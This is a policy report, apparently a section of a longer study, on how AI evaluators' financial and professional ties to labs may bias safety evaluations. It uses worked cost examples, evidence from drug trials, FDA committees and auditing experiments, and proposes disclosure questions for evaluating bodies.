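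A lab's name can add to the researcher's standing too. Yue (2023) observes in *I, Google* that computer scientists typically treat corporate involvement as a mark of prestige, whereas in the social sciences it is more likely to suggest bias. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told Tiku that a friend on Capitol Hill claimed lawmakers prefer experts with some industry affiliation. That is one person's second-hand impression, but if it is right, declaring a tie to a lab could make an evaluator more persuasive to lawmakers when they ought to allow for possible bias.

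Researchers give up some pay for the freedom to publish. *Academia and the “AI Brain Drain”* (2026), an essay on Schneier on Security that first appeared in *Nature*, cites studies in which companies that allowed publication could hire researchers for roughly 20% less than those that forbade it. At that rate, researchers would value a $150,000 post with permission to publish about as much as a $187,500 post without it. A lab that lets its part-time professors publish therefore saves money, and if it later blocks a paper, the professors lose a freedom they accepted lower pay to get.

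Some of these incentives exist before anyone has made an offer, so a register of second posts would not record them. Casper said that most people on the floor of his former office at MIT had some idea of working for Anthropic in the future, and he thinks such hopes can narrow what people choose to study and recommend. He has said publicly that he would never work for a big technology company, though he would accept a lab's money through a third party.

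### A worked example of the stake

The following figures are invented. An evaluator has a part-time post at a lab that pays $150,000 a year, and owns $1 million of its equity. They are about to report a serious problem with the lab's model. Suppose that publishing the finding would lower the value of the shares by 2% and raise the chance that the lab does not renew the post by 10 percentage points. If losing the post means losing one year's pay, the expected cost to the evaluator is:

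(equity × fall in share value) + (annual pay × added chance of non-renewal)

The total is $35,000 ($20,000 plus $15,000). The same calculation gives very different results for an unpaid title and for a finding about a rival lab.

| Case | Effect on equity | Effect on renewal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid post, critical finding about the same lab | 2% of $1 million lost: −$20,000 | 10 points on $150,000: −$15,000 | −$35,000 |
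| Unpaid title with no equity, critical finding about the same lab | $0 | $0 in pay | $0 |
| Paid post, critical finding about a rival, whose customers switch to the evaluator's lab | shares rise 1%: +$10,000 | non-renewal 2 points less likely: +$3,000 | +$13,000 |
| Paid post, critical finding about a rival, which alarms investors in every lab | shares fall 1%: −$10,000 | no change | −$10,000 |

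The $35,000 is nearly a quarter of the annual pay from the post. It is also about 40% of what an average academic AI researcher earned in 2021, which Akcigit and colleagues put at $87,000. Their average includes doctoral students and adjuncts as well as professors.

The result depends heavily on how much a finding affects the share price, and a 2% drop is a lot for one evaluation. A routine criticism might lower the price by 0.1%, which would cost this evaluator $1,000 in equity. The possible loss of the post would then matter much more than the loss on the shares. If a finding delayed a major release, the loss on the shares could matter more.

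Vesting terms also matter. Labs often grant equity that vests over several years, and the holder loses any unvested shares on leaving. If half of this evaluator's shares are unvested, the added 10% chance of non-renewal also puts $490,000 of equity at risk (half of the $1 million holding after its 2% fall). That raises the expected cost by $49,000, to $84,000. Someone who asks only about the salary and the number of shares would miss that $49,000, which is more than half of the total.

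An unpaid title has no cost in the table, which counts only money. If the title gives its holder computing time that would otherwise cost $200,000 a year, a 10-point rise in the chance of losing it is an expected loss of $20,000, the same as the fall in the shares in the paid case. The expected loss would match the full $35,000 if the holder valued everything the title brings at $350,000. Few people would value an honorary title that highly, but a researcher whose whole programme depends on access to an unreleased model might.

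A flaw found in a rival's model can help or hurt the evaluator's own lab. If only the rival's model has the flaw, customers may move to the evaluator's lab. If every lab's models probably have it, investors may sell shares in all of them. The evaluator may not know which will happen, and a reader of the report certainly cannot tell from the tie alone. This is a good reason for a recusal as broad as Paul Christiano's, which covers all model evaluations.

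The evaluator could also lose money by softening the report. Suppose exposure would cost them $1 million in future earnings. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss is $50,000, which is more than the $35,000 at stake in the finding, but at 2% it is only $20,000. The two amounts are equal at 3.5%, so the same contract may go from fairly safe to risky when other people can't repeat the test. These sums measure the incentive to soften a report, not how much such incentives actually change findings.

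### How common outside posts are

The newest detailed figures come from Akcigit and colleagues. Among AI researchers whose main job was at a university, the share with more than one job rose from 9.9% in 2001–2016 to 11.5% in 2017–2021, while the share among scientists in general did not change. The AI researchers earned 6.3% of their income from second jobs in industry in the earlier period and 7.6% in the later one. For scientists in general, the share of income from second jobs stayed at roughly 5%.

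The data end the year before ChatGPT's release and cover only jobs on an employer's payroll. US companies report consulting and contract income on a different tax form, which is not included in the records that Akcigit and colleagues used. A professor whom a lab pays as an outside adviser, or someone with an unpaid title, would therefore not appear as having a second job. But the 11.5% also includes people whose second job had nothing to do with AI companies, such as teaching at another university.

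Counts based on publications are much lower. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, citing data from Hottenrott and colleagues, reports that the combination of a university and a company made up between less than 3% and 4.6% of cases among authors with several affiliations, depending on the discipline. But researchers can have a company job without listing it on every paper. Yue collected papers from years in which researchers had listed both a university and a company on at least one publication. In 56% of these papers, no author listed a company. Yue infers that such researchers leave the company out when they work with their university team. Anyone who relies on a paper's listed affiliations to find an evaluator's ties is likely to miss many of them.

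More recent counts are rougher. 爱范儿, a Chinese technology publication, cites an estimate by *The Atlantic* that at least 80 current or former professors work at four leading AI companies. The estimate does not distinguish those who kept a university post from those who resigned. None of these figures separate people who evaluate models from other AI researchers, so they give only a loose idea of how common the problem is in evaluation.

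### The dispute over Facebook's dual affiliations

In 2018 computer scientists argued publicly about whether one person should work for a university and a technology company at the same time. Facebook had made such posts a standard way of staffing Facebook AI Research (FAIR). That July, Facebook (2018) announced several academic hires and said that many of its researchers split their time between FAIR and a university. Joelle Pineau did so with McGill, for instance, and Devi Parikh and Dhruv Batra with Georgia Tech. Axios' *A feud atop AI's commanding heights* reported that Facebook had hired at least a dozen people into such roles. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist and a professor at New York University, spent 80% of his time at the company.

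Facebook argued that the professors could keep teaching, supervising students and publishing regularly, much as professors of medicine, law and business also practise their professions. It gave the universities millions of dollars and supported doctoral students, which it said would reduce the time professors spent raising money. GeekWire reported that LeCun told reporters the company took only one or two people from each university and was "not too possessive" about intellectual property. Jitendra Malik of Berkeley, who spent most of his time at Facebook, said that researchers there chose their own topics and could publish results that reflected badly on the company. He and others also valued the data and computing power. Murray Shanahan, who had posts at DeepMind and Imperial College London, told Matthews that his main reason was the chance to do research full-time, with excellent resources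 and colleagues.

Another argument for such posts is that they bring knowledge back to the university. Gonzalez describes an ideal cycle in which academics learn in industry how advanced systems work and then return to teach it. This applies strongly to safety, because someone who has never seen how a lab trains and tests its models may not know which questions to ask. Gonzalez doubts that the cycle will continue if most of those who leave don't return. A part-time post at least keeps the professor teaching for part of the week.

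Ben Recht of Berkeley and two other computer science professors replied to Facebook in a blog post called "You Cannot Serve Two Masters". According to Axios, they argued that dual affiliation harmed students and held back research and innovation. Oren Etzioni, then head of the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, said that industrial laboratories were "also accountable to the corporation". Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon thought this affected which questions they studied. He suggested that an academic might study how social media changes the way people think, while a social network might want to know whether sad posts keep people on the site longer. Martin Stratmann, president of Germany's Max Planck Society, told Matthews that his organisation allowed no joint appointments because it wanted to set its own rules.

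Etzioni proposed dividing the time equally rather than 80–20 in the company's favour. That would help students but do less to reduce a conflict of interest. Suppose a full-time post pays $300,000. Cutting the company's share of the professor's time from 80% to 50% would reduce the professor's company pay from $240,000 to $150,000, and the expected loss from a 10-point rise in the chance of non-renewal from $24,000 to $15,000. The professor's existing shares would be worth the same. Other critics wanted companies to fund endowed chairs, fellowships and grants instead. These would remove the professor's personal contract, but a department that relied on the money might still hesitate to offend the company.

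The two sides argued mainly about students, time and the direction of research. Few people then had to judge whether a company's AI model was safe enough to release, so the dispute offers little direct evidence about evaluators. The closest issue was whether appointees could speak freely. Before joining DeepMind, Shanahan had wondered whether he would still be able to talk freely to the press, and after a year he reported "so far, so good". DeepMind's spokeswoman did not answer Matthews' questions about restrictions on what its joint appointees could publish. Malik and Shanahan knew their situations well, but each was describing a current employer. Claims that companies block publication are no easier to check. Brad Carson, a former university president, told Tiku in 2026 that former academics had sent him policy papers their technology employers would not let them publish, but he declined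 to name the companies. He also chairs a political fundraising committee whose backers include Anthropic.

The concern has since widened from teaching to oversight. Frazier (2026) warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as labs draw professors and students out of universities, society may lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. A second post at a lab can add to that loss if the professor would otherwise have stayed at the university full time, or limit it if the professor would otherwise have resigned.

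### What Yue's study measured

Recht and his co-authors had claimed that company ties held back research, and Yue later tested a similar claim. Yue identified 3,965 AI researchers who had listed a university and a company on the same paper, and compared papers that each researcher had written in the same year with different teams. In 2018, for example, Pineau published a paper with industry colleagues on reinforcement learning and one with university colleagues on controlling a smart wheelchair. Comparing papers by the same researcher avoids much of the bias that arises because companies hire unusually successful people.

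At the leading AI conferences, papers with company involvement received an average of 115 citations within five years, 202% more than the average of 38 for papers without it. Among papers by the dual-affiliated researchers, the difference was 71%. It fell to between 12% and 44%, depending on the statistical model, when Yue also controlled for the individual researcher, the year, the university and the team's experience. Most of the original gap therefore came from whom the companies had hired. The remainder may not be an effect of company involvement either, because researchers may take some ideas to their company team and others to their university team, so Yue calls it a conditional correlation.

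Yue explains the pattern with a simple model. A university researcher picks the project with the greatest scientific value, and a company researcher picks the one with the greatest value to the company. The company's data, computing and engineers then multiply the project's scientific value by a factor R. If R is large enough, the company's papers are better on average even though its researchers did not choose projects for their scientific value. The advantage should be greatest when a project is valuable to both science and the company. Consistent with this, papers written entirely under company affiliations were 54% more likely to be among the most cited 5%, and the citation advantage was larger at companies that published more research.

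Company involvement also changed the choice of subjects. It raised the probability that a paper was in computer science by about 7 percentage points. It lowered the probability of a medical paper by 53% and of a biochemistry paper by 74%, relative to their usual rates. The subject labels come from the journal or conference and are a crude guide to what a company wants, but the shift is large. An evaluator with a second post could similarly develop better tools for the risks the lab wants to understand and give less attention to the others, so the set of tests might leave out something important even if each test were sound.

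Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper. A biased evaluation could still be highly cited, so Yue's results do not show whether the researchers were impartial about their companies. Yue also considered whether companies might create the citation advantage by blocking weaker papers, but found this unlikely because companies would suppress papers that threatened their business, and these need not be scientifically weak. That reasoning supports the estimate of scientific impact, but in safety evaluation, the papers that threaten the business are the ones that most need to be published.

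## Judging how far a tie may shift an evaluator's findings

An evaluator who would lose $35,000 by reporting a flaw has a reason to soften the report, but plenty of people in that position would report the flaw anyway. There seem to be no data on how many AI evaluators would not. No published study appears to have compared the verdicts of evaluators who have ties to a lab with those of evaluators who have none. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, November 2026) lists the effect of conflicts of interest on AI evaluators' judgement among the subjects that still need research.

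Anyone judging how far a tie may shift an evaluator's findings must today borrow evidence from other fields. Medicine has the most data, because thousands of drug trials report both who paid and what the researchers found. Auditing has experiments, which medicine lacks, in which the experimenters decided which participants had a conflict of interest.

### What a direct study would have to compare

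Comparing published evaluations by people with and without a post at a lab would not settle how far the tie shifts findings. The two groups often see different models, on different terms, and the lab may have hired the first group because they already thought well of its work. If their reports were milder, the cause could be the tie, the models, the terms of access or the hiring.

In a better study, researchers would give both groups the same material, such as the scores, transcripts and safety argument for one model, and ask them whether the evidence supports the lab's conclusion. To rule out hiring as the explanation for any difference, the researchers would have to create the tie themselves, for instance by randomly assigning evaluators to work for the lab or an insurer during the study. They would also need to know the right answer, which they could ensure by planting an error in the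 material or using an old model whose abilities have since become clear. Otherwise, they couldn't tell whether the lab's evaluators were too lenient or the insurer's were too harsh.

Such a study would need a lot of people. Suppose that 50% of evaluators without a tie accept the lab's conclusion and 60% of those with a tie do. The usual formula for the size of each group is:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1²

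If each person judges one case, this requires about 385 people per group, or 770 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. There may not be that many people with real experience of evaluating frontier models. Asking each person to judge several cases would reduce the number needed.

*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* includes an easier method, comparing the same researchers' work before and after they join a company. Applied to evaluators, this would control for lasting differences between people, such as a generally trusting temperament. It would not rule out that someone took the post because they had already come to trust the lab.

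### Company money and the results of drug trials

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products, much as labs run or pay for many evaluations of their own models. In 2017, Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review that combined 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Together the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

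Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of the independent studies found that a product worked, about 64% of sponsored studies would. Sponsored studies were also only 0.83 times as likely to reach conclusions that agreed with their own results. Some of the slant therefore lay in how the researchers described their results, and a reader who checked only the numbers would have missed it.

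The reviewers found little sign that careless methods explain the difference. Sponsored studies were about as good as the others at assigning patients at random and following them up, and better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment. The reviewers concluded that the standard checks for bias miss whatever is causing the difference. A company can run a flawless trial against a weak alternative. It can also sponsor mainly drugs it has good reason to think will work, in which case some of the difference reflects better drugs, not bias. The reviewers write that sponsorship "leads to" favourable results, but a comparison of this kind can't establish cause on its own.

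Safety evaluators look for danger, so the closest comparison in the review is with studies' findings about harm. The review's evidence is weakest here because only four papers covered harm, and the ratio of 1.37 has an interval from 0.64 to 2.93, so sponsored studies could be either more or less likely to report favourably on harms. The comparison is also inexact because the review measured who paid for the study, whereas a side appointment benefits the researcher personally.

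### Investigators with personal ties

In *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes*, Ahn, Woodbridge and colleagues (2017) took a random sample of 195 drug trials published in 2013 and looked for financial ties between the drug's manufacturer and the first and last authors, who usually make the main decisions. They counted consultancy and speaking fees, jobs, shares, travel money and patents, but not research grants, which go to the institution. They also searched beyond the investigators' own declarations and found ties for 34 who had declared none in the paper.

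| | Positive result | Negative result | Share positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one investigator with a tie | 103 | 29 | 78% |
| No tie found | 33 | 30 | 52% |

The odds of a positive result were 103 to 29 in the first group and 33 to 30 in the second, so the odds ratio is about 3.2. It rose to 3.57 (1.7 to 7.7) when Ahn and colleagues adjusted for who had funded the trial, and was 3.37 after they also adjusted for features such as sample size and type of comparison. An odds ratio always looks more dramatic than the difference in percentages, but the difference here, 26 points, is still large.

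The association between investigators' ties to companies and positive trial results is not necessarily due to bias. Ahn and colleagues point out that their one-year snapshot cannot establish cause, and that companies would be expected to seek out leading experts. They also did not formally assess the quality of the trials. Negative trials by investigators with ties may be less likely to reach a journal, which would produce the same pattern even if every published result were correct. Some ties may also have followed the results. Ahn and colleagues searched for ties in the two years before publication, by which time a company might already have known that a trial had gone well and rewarded the investigator with a consultancy.

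The most relevant trials for academics who evaluate models without lab funding are those that no company paid for. Among these, the odds ratio for declared ties was 2.53, but the interval ran from 0.42 to 15, so the sample was far too small to support a useful conclusion.

Other studies of trial authors disagree. Lundh and Bero (2017), in *The ties that bind*, attribute this partly to the difficulty of separating the influence of authors' ties from that of company funding, since authors with ties also tend to run company-funded trials. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, avoided some of this problem by comparing 409 trials that all had company sponsors. Results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of trials with a company employee among the authors and in 78.8% of those without one, an odds ratio of 2.9. This difference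 may arise partly because companies assign their own staff to the trials they consider most promising. *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, a review of 178 hand surgery trials, found no relationship between authors' conflicts and results that favoured the funder.

### Votes on drug advisory committees

Members of the US Food and Drug Administration's advisory committees read evidence that a company has submitted, question it and vote. They do not run trials themselves, so their task is similar to reviewing a lab's risk report. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) analysed 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. Two earlier studies had found no significant link between members' interests and their votes, but they covered far fewer votes.

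Her main contribution was to separate members with ties only to the sponsor (the company seeking approval) from those who also had ties to its competitors. The third column converts each odds ratio into the chance of a favourable vote from a member otherwise equally likely to vote either way.

| Member's ties | Odds ratio for a vote in the sponsor's favour | If the chance would otherwise be 50% |
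|---|---|---|
| Sponsor only, any kind | 1.49 (p = 0.03) | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (p = 0.48) | 54% |
| Advisory board of the sponsor only | 4.97 (p = 0.005) | 83% |

The kind of tie also mattered. The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2014) adds that members who owned part of the sponsor or were its paid speakers, and had no such tie to a competitor, were also more likely to vote in the sponsor's favor. Members who received honoraria from both the sponsor and its competitors were less likely to do so than members with no ties.

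An evaluator with posts at three labs may be safer than one with a post at a single lab, since the interests could cancel out and an expert whom several companies want has less to fear from offending one of them. But the study's figures are too imprecise to establish that the two groups differ. If the p-values come from ordinary tests, the 95% interval for members with ties to both sides runs from roughly 0.8 to 1.75, which includes 1.49. The interval for advisory boards is about 1.6 to 15, so that effect is probably real but could be modest or very large.

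These ties were also not assigned at random. A company choosing an advisory board would probably invite experts who already believe in its approach, and they might have voted for the drug without ever joining. A committee that wants a neutral reviewer has a problem whether the expert formed that opinion before or after joining the board. The difference matters more for the remedy, because resigning from the board would help only if the seat had changed the expert's opinion.

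*FDA Advisory Committees* (Golec and Cooper, January 2015), written for a law and economics centre at George Mason University, examined conflicts and voting. The same month, Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, described research in which the researchers, apparently Golec and Cooper, argued that conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes. This can be true even if Pham-Kanter is right about individual members. She has since estimated the difference for members with a tie to the sponsor at about 10 percentage points, according to AJMC, a managed-care journal. At the median meeting, about 13% of those present had a conflict. On a committee of 12, that is one or two people, and a 10-point shift in their votes would add about 0.16 of a vote to the sponsor's total on average, which would seldom change a majority.

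Most model evaluations have no such protection. A few people may design the tests, run them and write the report. If one of the two lead authors leans towards the lab, there aren't ten colleagues to outvote them.

### Experiments with people in an auditor's role

In all of these medical studies, companies and experts had chosen each other. In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) avoided that problem by assigning the roles themselves. They gave 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest US accounting firms five invented cases where the accounting rules were unclear. Half of the auditors read that the company had hired them, and the other half read that they worked for an outside investor. Those assigned to the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the others. No money was involved and nobody had to meet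 a client. The auditors were also unusually wary, because they had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, which had collapsed after a criminal conviction, and the consent form they signed mentioned bias.

The second experiment tested whether people could drop a partisan role when they had a reason to. Groups of four volunteers played a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each in the sale of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the advisers privately estimated the company's value, and earned extra money if they came close to an expert panel's valuation of $14 million. The sellers' advisers put it at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. The gap was more than half the experts' valuation, even though every adviser had read the same documents and would have gained by being neutral.

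How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to these private estimates. Some received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and some could hope for further business. But there were only 56 advisers, or about nine for each combination of role and pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The sums were also only a few dollars, so the result does not show that $1 million in shares has no effect. Pay did affect the advice that clients saw. Only 17% of the advisers who hoped for further business endorsed their client's valuation unchanged, compared with about half of the rest, and most of those who proposed a change moved it further in the client's favour.

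A third experiment varied how well the adviser knew the client, from anonymity to a few minutes of friendly conversation. The role again shifted the private estimates, but closeness had no significant effect.

The advisers knew that their role had influenced them, but underestimated by how much. In the second experiment, the buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by $0.13 million on average, but the estimates were $4.2 million below the experts' figure. In the third, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts, but only 25% were. An evaluator's sincere assurance that a post has not affected their judgement is therefore weak evidence. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, had earlier proposed a theory, which they call moral seduction, of why professionals are often unaware of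 how far a conflict has compromised them.

These experiments are the best evidence that a tie can cause a shift in judgement, but the volunteers were not evaluating AI, and advising one side in a sale is more partisan than most side appointments. The evaluator most like these volunteers is probably someone who has helped build or defend a lab's safety methods and then has to judge whether they are good enough. A professor who gives the lab one seminar a year has much less to defend.

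### Industry ties in AI and social media research

Recent work on technology research is closer to this report's subject, but it measures how common ties are more than how they affect findings. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* covers 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's language models. At least one author was affiliated with a company in 27.65% of the papers, and the share peaked at 36% in 2022. The researchers labelled the affiliations by computer and did not examine the papers' findings.

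In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Joseph Bak-Coleman and his colleagues examined 295 articles about social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They searched public records for authors who had recently worked for, collaborated with or received money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but a reader could have identified them in only 20%. Of the 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the researchers thought the journal's rules covered.

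Those hidden ties would be a serious problem for a study of AI evaluators. Suppose a tie raises the chance of a lenient verdict from 50% to 60%, but 42% of the people in the "no tie" group have an unnoticed tie. That group would then give lenient verdicts about 54% of the time, and the measured effect would shrink from 10 points to about 6. A finding of no effect could simply mean that the researchers had misclassified people.

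Finding a comparison group might also be hard, because almost all researchers with six or more articles in these journals had ties to industry. About a third of the articles with an academic editor went to an editor with such ties, so people with ties were also judging other people's work.

Bak-Coleman and his colleagues found that industry ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms themselves work. The companies may have steered researchers away from their products, or they may have supported people who were already more interested in users. The data do not distinguish between these explanations. The analysis also did not test whether researchers with ties reached conclusions more favorable to the companies than other researchers did on the same topic. Yue's finding that company teams wrote fewer medical papers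 leaves the same question open.

Labs' choice of evaluators can bias a whole field even if every evaluator is honest. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) argues that labs might prefer to work with outside groups whose evaluations are easier to pass. If a lab picks the most lenient of five sincere evaluators, it will get a lenient report without anyone having changed their mind. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) raises a related concern that firms selling a lab both training data and evaluations have an incentive to build tests on which the lab's models score well. Both arguments are plausible, but neither paper measures how often this happens.

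*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates evaluators that depend on income from the AI companies they assess. In the runs where language models made the decisions, a company called Apex gained about 8 percentage points of share on average, while the proportion of its resources devoted to safety fell by about 2 points. The researchers had expected share to move towards companies that invest in safety. They had also removed the usual delay in reporting results, which gives inflated scores the greatest possible effect. A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is internally consistent, but its numbers depend on its assumptions and are not estimates of how real evaluators behave.

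### Where judgement enters a model evaluation

A tie can influence a finding only where the evaluator has a choice. The Cochrane reviewers identified several such places in a drug trial: the framing of the question, the design, the conduct, the analysis, selective reporting and "spin" in the conclusions (Medical Xpress, 2017). Ahn and colleagues cite a survey in which 15.5% of 3,247 US government-funded scientists admitted to changing a study's design, methods or results under pressure from a funder. A model evaluation involves at least as many choices, because its methods are newer and less standardised.

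An evaluator first chooses what to test. One worried about a model deceiving its developers will design different tests from one worried about biological weapons, and a lab might find one set much more convenient. The version of the model tested also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version, run shortly before release, could not have caught recent incidents that began much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to become an embedded evaluator, working inside a lab with access similar to an employee's, but the argument can be judged on its merits.

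The evaluator then decides how hard to try to draw out a capability. AISI's results with a larger token budget show how much this can matter. Better prompts and tools, and more attempts, can also raise a score. Stopping early rarely looks like bias, because time and money are limited and every evaluation has to stop somewhere. Deciding when to stop is probably where a well-meaning evaluator can most easily go wrong, since someone who expects the model to be harmless will feel sooner that they have tried enough than someone who expects trouble.

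Scoring also requires judgement. METR, for example, roughly halved its estimate for GPT-5.4 by excluding some successes. Many evaluators now give part of the scoring to another AI model. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) reports that a medical AI's apparent safety changes with the choice of judge, including whether the judge comes from the same company as the model being tested. This finding concerns AI judges, not people with side appointments, but an evaluator with a tie may well be the one who picks the judge.

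A tie deserves much more attention when a model's score is close to a threshold, because a few small choices can then change the outcome. Suppose a lab has promised extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks, and a model completes 56. The evaluator rejects four successes because the model may have exploited a flaw in the scoring. The evaluator also decides that a smaller token budget would be more realistic, which removes three successes that came near the end of a long run. The score is now 49, so the lab does not have to add the safeguards. A colleague could defend either decision. If the model had completed 80 tasks, the same two decisions would have left it at 73, and the lab would still have to add the safeguards.

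Evaluators also choose how to word their findings, and a tie may influence that choice. "We found no evidence of dangerous capability" and "our tests were too limited to rule out dangerous capability" can describe the same data. The mismatch between results and conclusions in sponsored drug studies suggests that this influence is a real risk.

The last step is the decision to publish, which the lab often makes. Kalkar and colleagues observe that labs largely control what gets tested, who tests it, what becomes public and how people interpret it. This is changing somewhat. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, although Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*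 (2026) that their access falls short of what OpenAI's chief executive had promised. Apollo Research warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such arrangements may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the lab's decisions.

An evaluator with deeper access can find more, but their findings also depend more on their own judgement. They see confidential material that outsiders can't check, decide which parts matter and summarise it for everyone else. A tie that would be tolerable for someone running a public benchmark, which any critic can repeat, may be too much for an evaluator with this kind of access.

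### Ranking ties by likely risk

The ranking below is for a person who would lead an evaluation of one lab's model. Ties to that lab alone rank above ties spread across several labs, and a working role ranks above a fee, because the auditing experiments suggest that taking someone's side affects judgement even when little money is involved. The order is approximate because the odds ratios come from different studies and are not directly comparable, and applying any of them to AI requires judgement. A large stake, a close result or a test that nobody can repeat should move a tie up the list.

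| Tie | Likely risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Current job at the assessed lab, including part-time | High | Data from drug trials with company authors (odds ratio 2.9); judgement for first place |
| Seat on the assessed lab's advisory board, no ties to rivals | High | Data from drug committees (4.97, imprecise) |
| Shares in the assessed lab only | High if they are a large part of the person's wealth | Data from drug committees for the direction; judgement for the size |
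| Consulting or speaking fees from the assessed lab only | Medium | Data from drug committees (1.49 for sponsor-only ties of any kind) |
| Payment from the assessed lab to the evaluator's organisation | Medium | Data from drug and device studies (risk ratio 1.27 for favourable results) |
| Hope of a job at the assessed lab, or of keeping access to its models | Medium | Judgement, with slight support from the auditing experiments |
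| Post at a rival lab only | Medium, in either direction | Judgement; drug committees showed no detectable bias |
| Similar ties to several competing labs | Low to medium | Data from drug committees (1.16, imprecise) |
| Post at a university that receives money from the assessed lab | Low to medium | Judgement |

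## Deciding what an evaluator must disclose

Nobody can place a tie they don't know about in that ranking, and readers can seldom find ties themselves, as Joseph Bak-Coleman and his colleagues showed for social media research. An evaluating body therefore needs to ask its evaluators a list of specific questions. If it only invites them to declare any conflicts, each person has to judge their own case, and the auditing experiments suggest that people underestimate how much a role affects them.

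The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that assess AI systems, has written a standard called *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, which includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025). The Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), links to early adopters, including METR. Outside criticism is useful because METR both helped write the standard and reports on its own compliance with it.

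Much of that criticism comes from Bak-Coleman's *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026). Section 2.4 of AEF-1 contains a broad condition, that the evaluator "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", and the checklist adds narrower questions. Bak-Coleman objects mainly to gaps in the narrower questions, which let an evaluator answer each one truthfully and still leave out a tie that the broad condition would cover.

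METR summarises its policy as mitigating conflicts where possible and disclosing "any unmitigated conflicts" in its reports. Under that wording, a reader might never hear of a conflict that METR considered mitigated. If an evaluator sold their shares in a lab a week before assessing it, METR could reasonably call the conflict mitigated, but some readers would still want to know.

### Which ties to declare

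Pay is the easiest tie to define, yet AEF-1's employment question covers only current jobs. The question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors", where the system provider is the assessed lab. Someone whose contract ended last week can answer no. Bak-Coleman cites a researcher who left OpenAI for METR and later worked on a METR report that assessed OpenAI. The report's checklist did not mention the earlier job because no question covered it.

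A declaration of equity should include options and unvested shares. In the worked example above, unvested shares accounted for more than half of what the evaluator stood to lose. Anthropic goes further and says evaluators shouldn't hold any equity in the company they evaluate.

Labs can also own part of an evaluator. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still has it. But the standard bans "organizational or financial control" only by the assessed lab, so a competitor's control would not by itself breach that clause.

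Disclosure rules that focus on money tend to miss unpaid titles, free computing and model access. Under the American Academy of Family Physicians' *Identification, Mitigation, and Disclosure Toolkit*, a medical course provider that accepts commercial support must tell learners the company's name before the course begins, and describe the support if it was in kind. A similar rule would suit computing credits. An AI evaluator could state the list price of any free tokens it uses. METR acknowledges in general terms that it uses free tokens, but readers can't tell from this whether the tokens cost the labs thousands of dollars or millions.

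Access to models is harder to put a value on. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with an evaluator's hope of access to the next model. Disclosure cannot remove that hope, but the evaluator can at least state how long the current access lasts and whether the lab may end it at will.

Contracts can limit what an evaluator may publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic made redactions and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted material. If METR had lacked that right, readers might have assumed they were seeing all the evidence.

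A promise not to criticise a former employer may be secret. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote that she signed a "secret general release" containing a non-disparagement clause when she left OpenAI. She later received legal advice suggesting that the agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, and in May 2024 OpenAI released most former employees from such clauses. An evaluating body can ask each person whether they are free to criticise every lab whose models they will assess, because someone under a secret clause can answer no without describing the contract.

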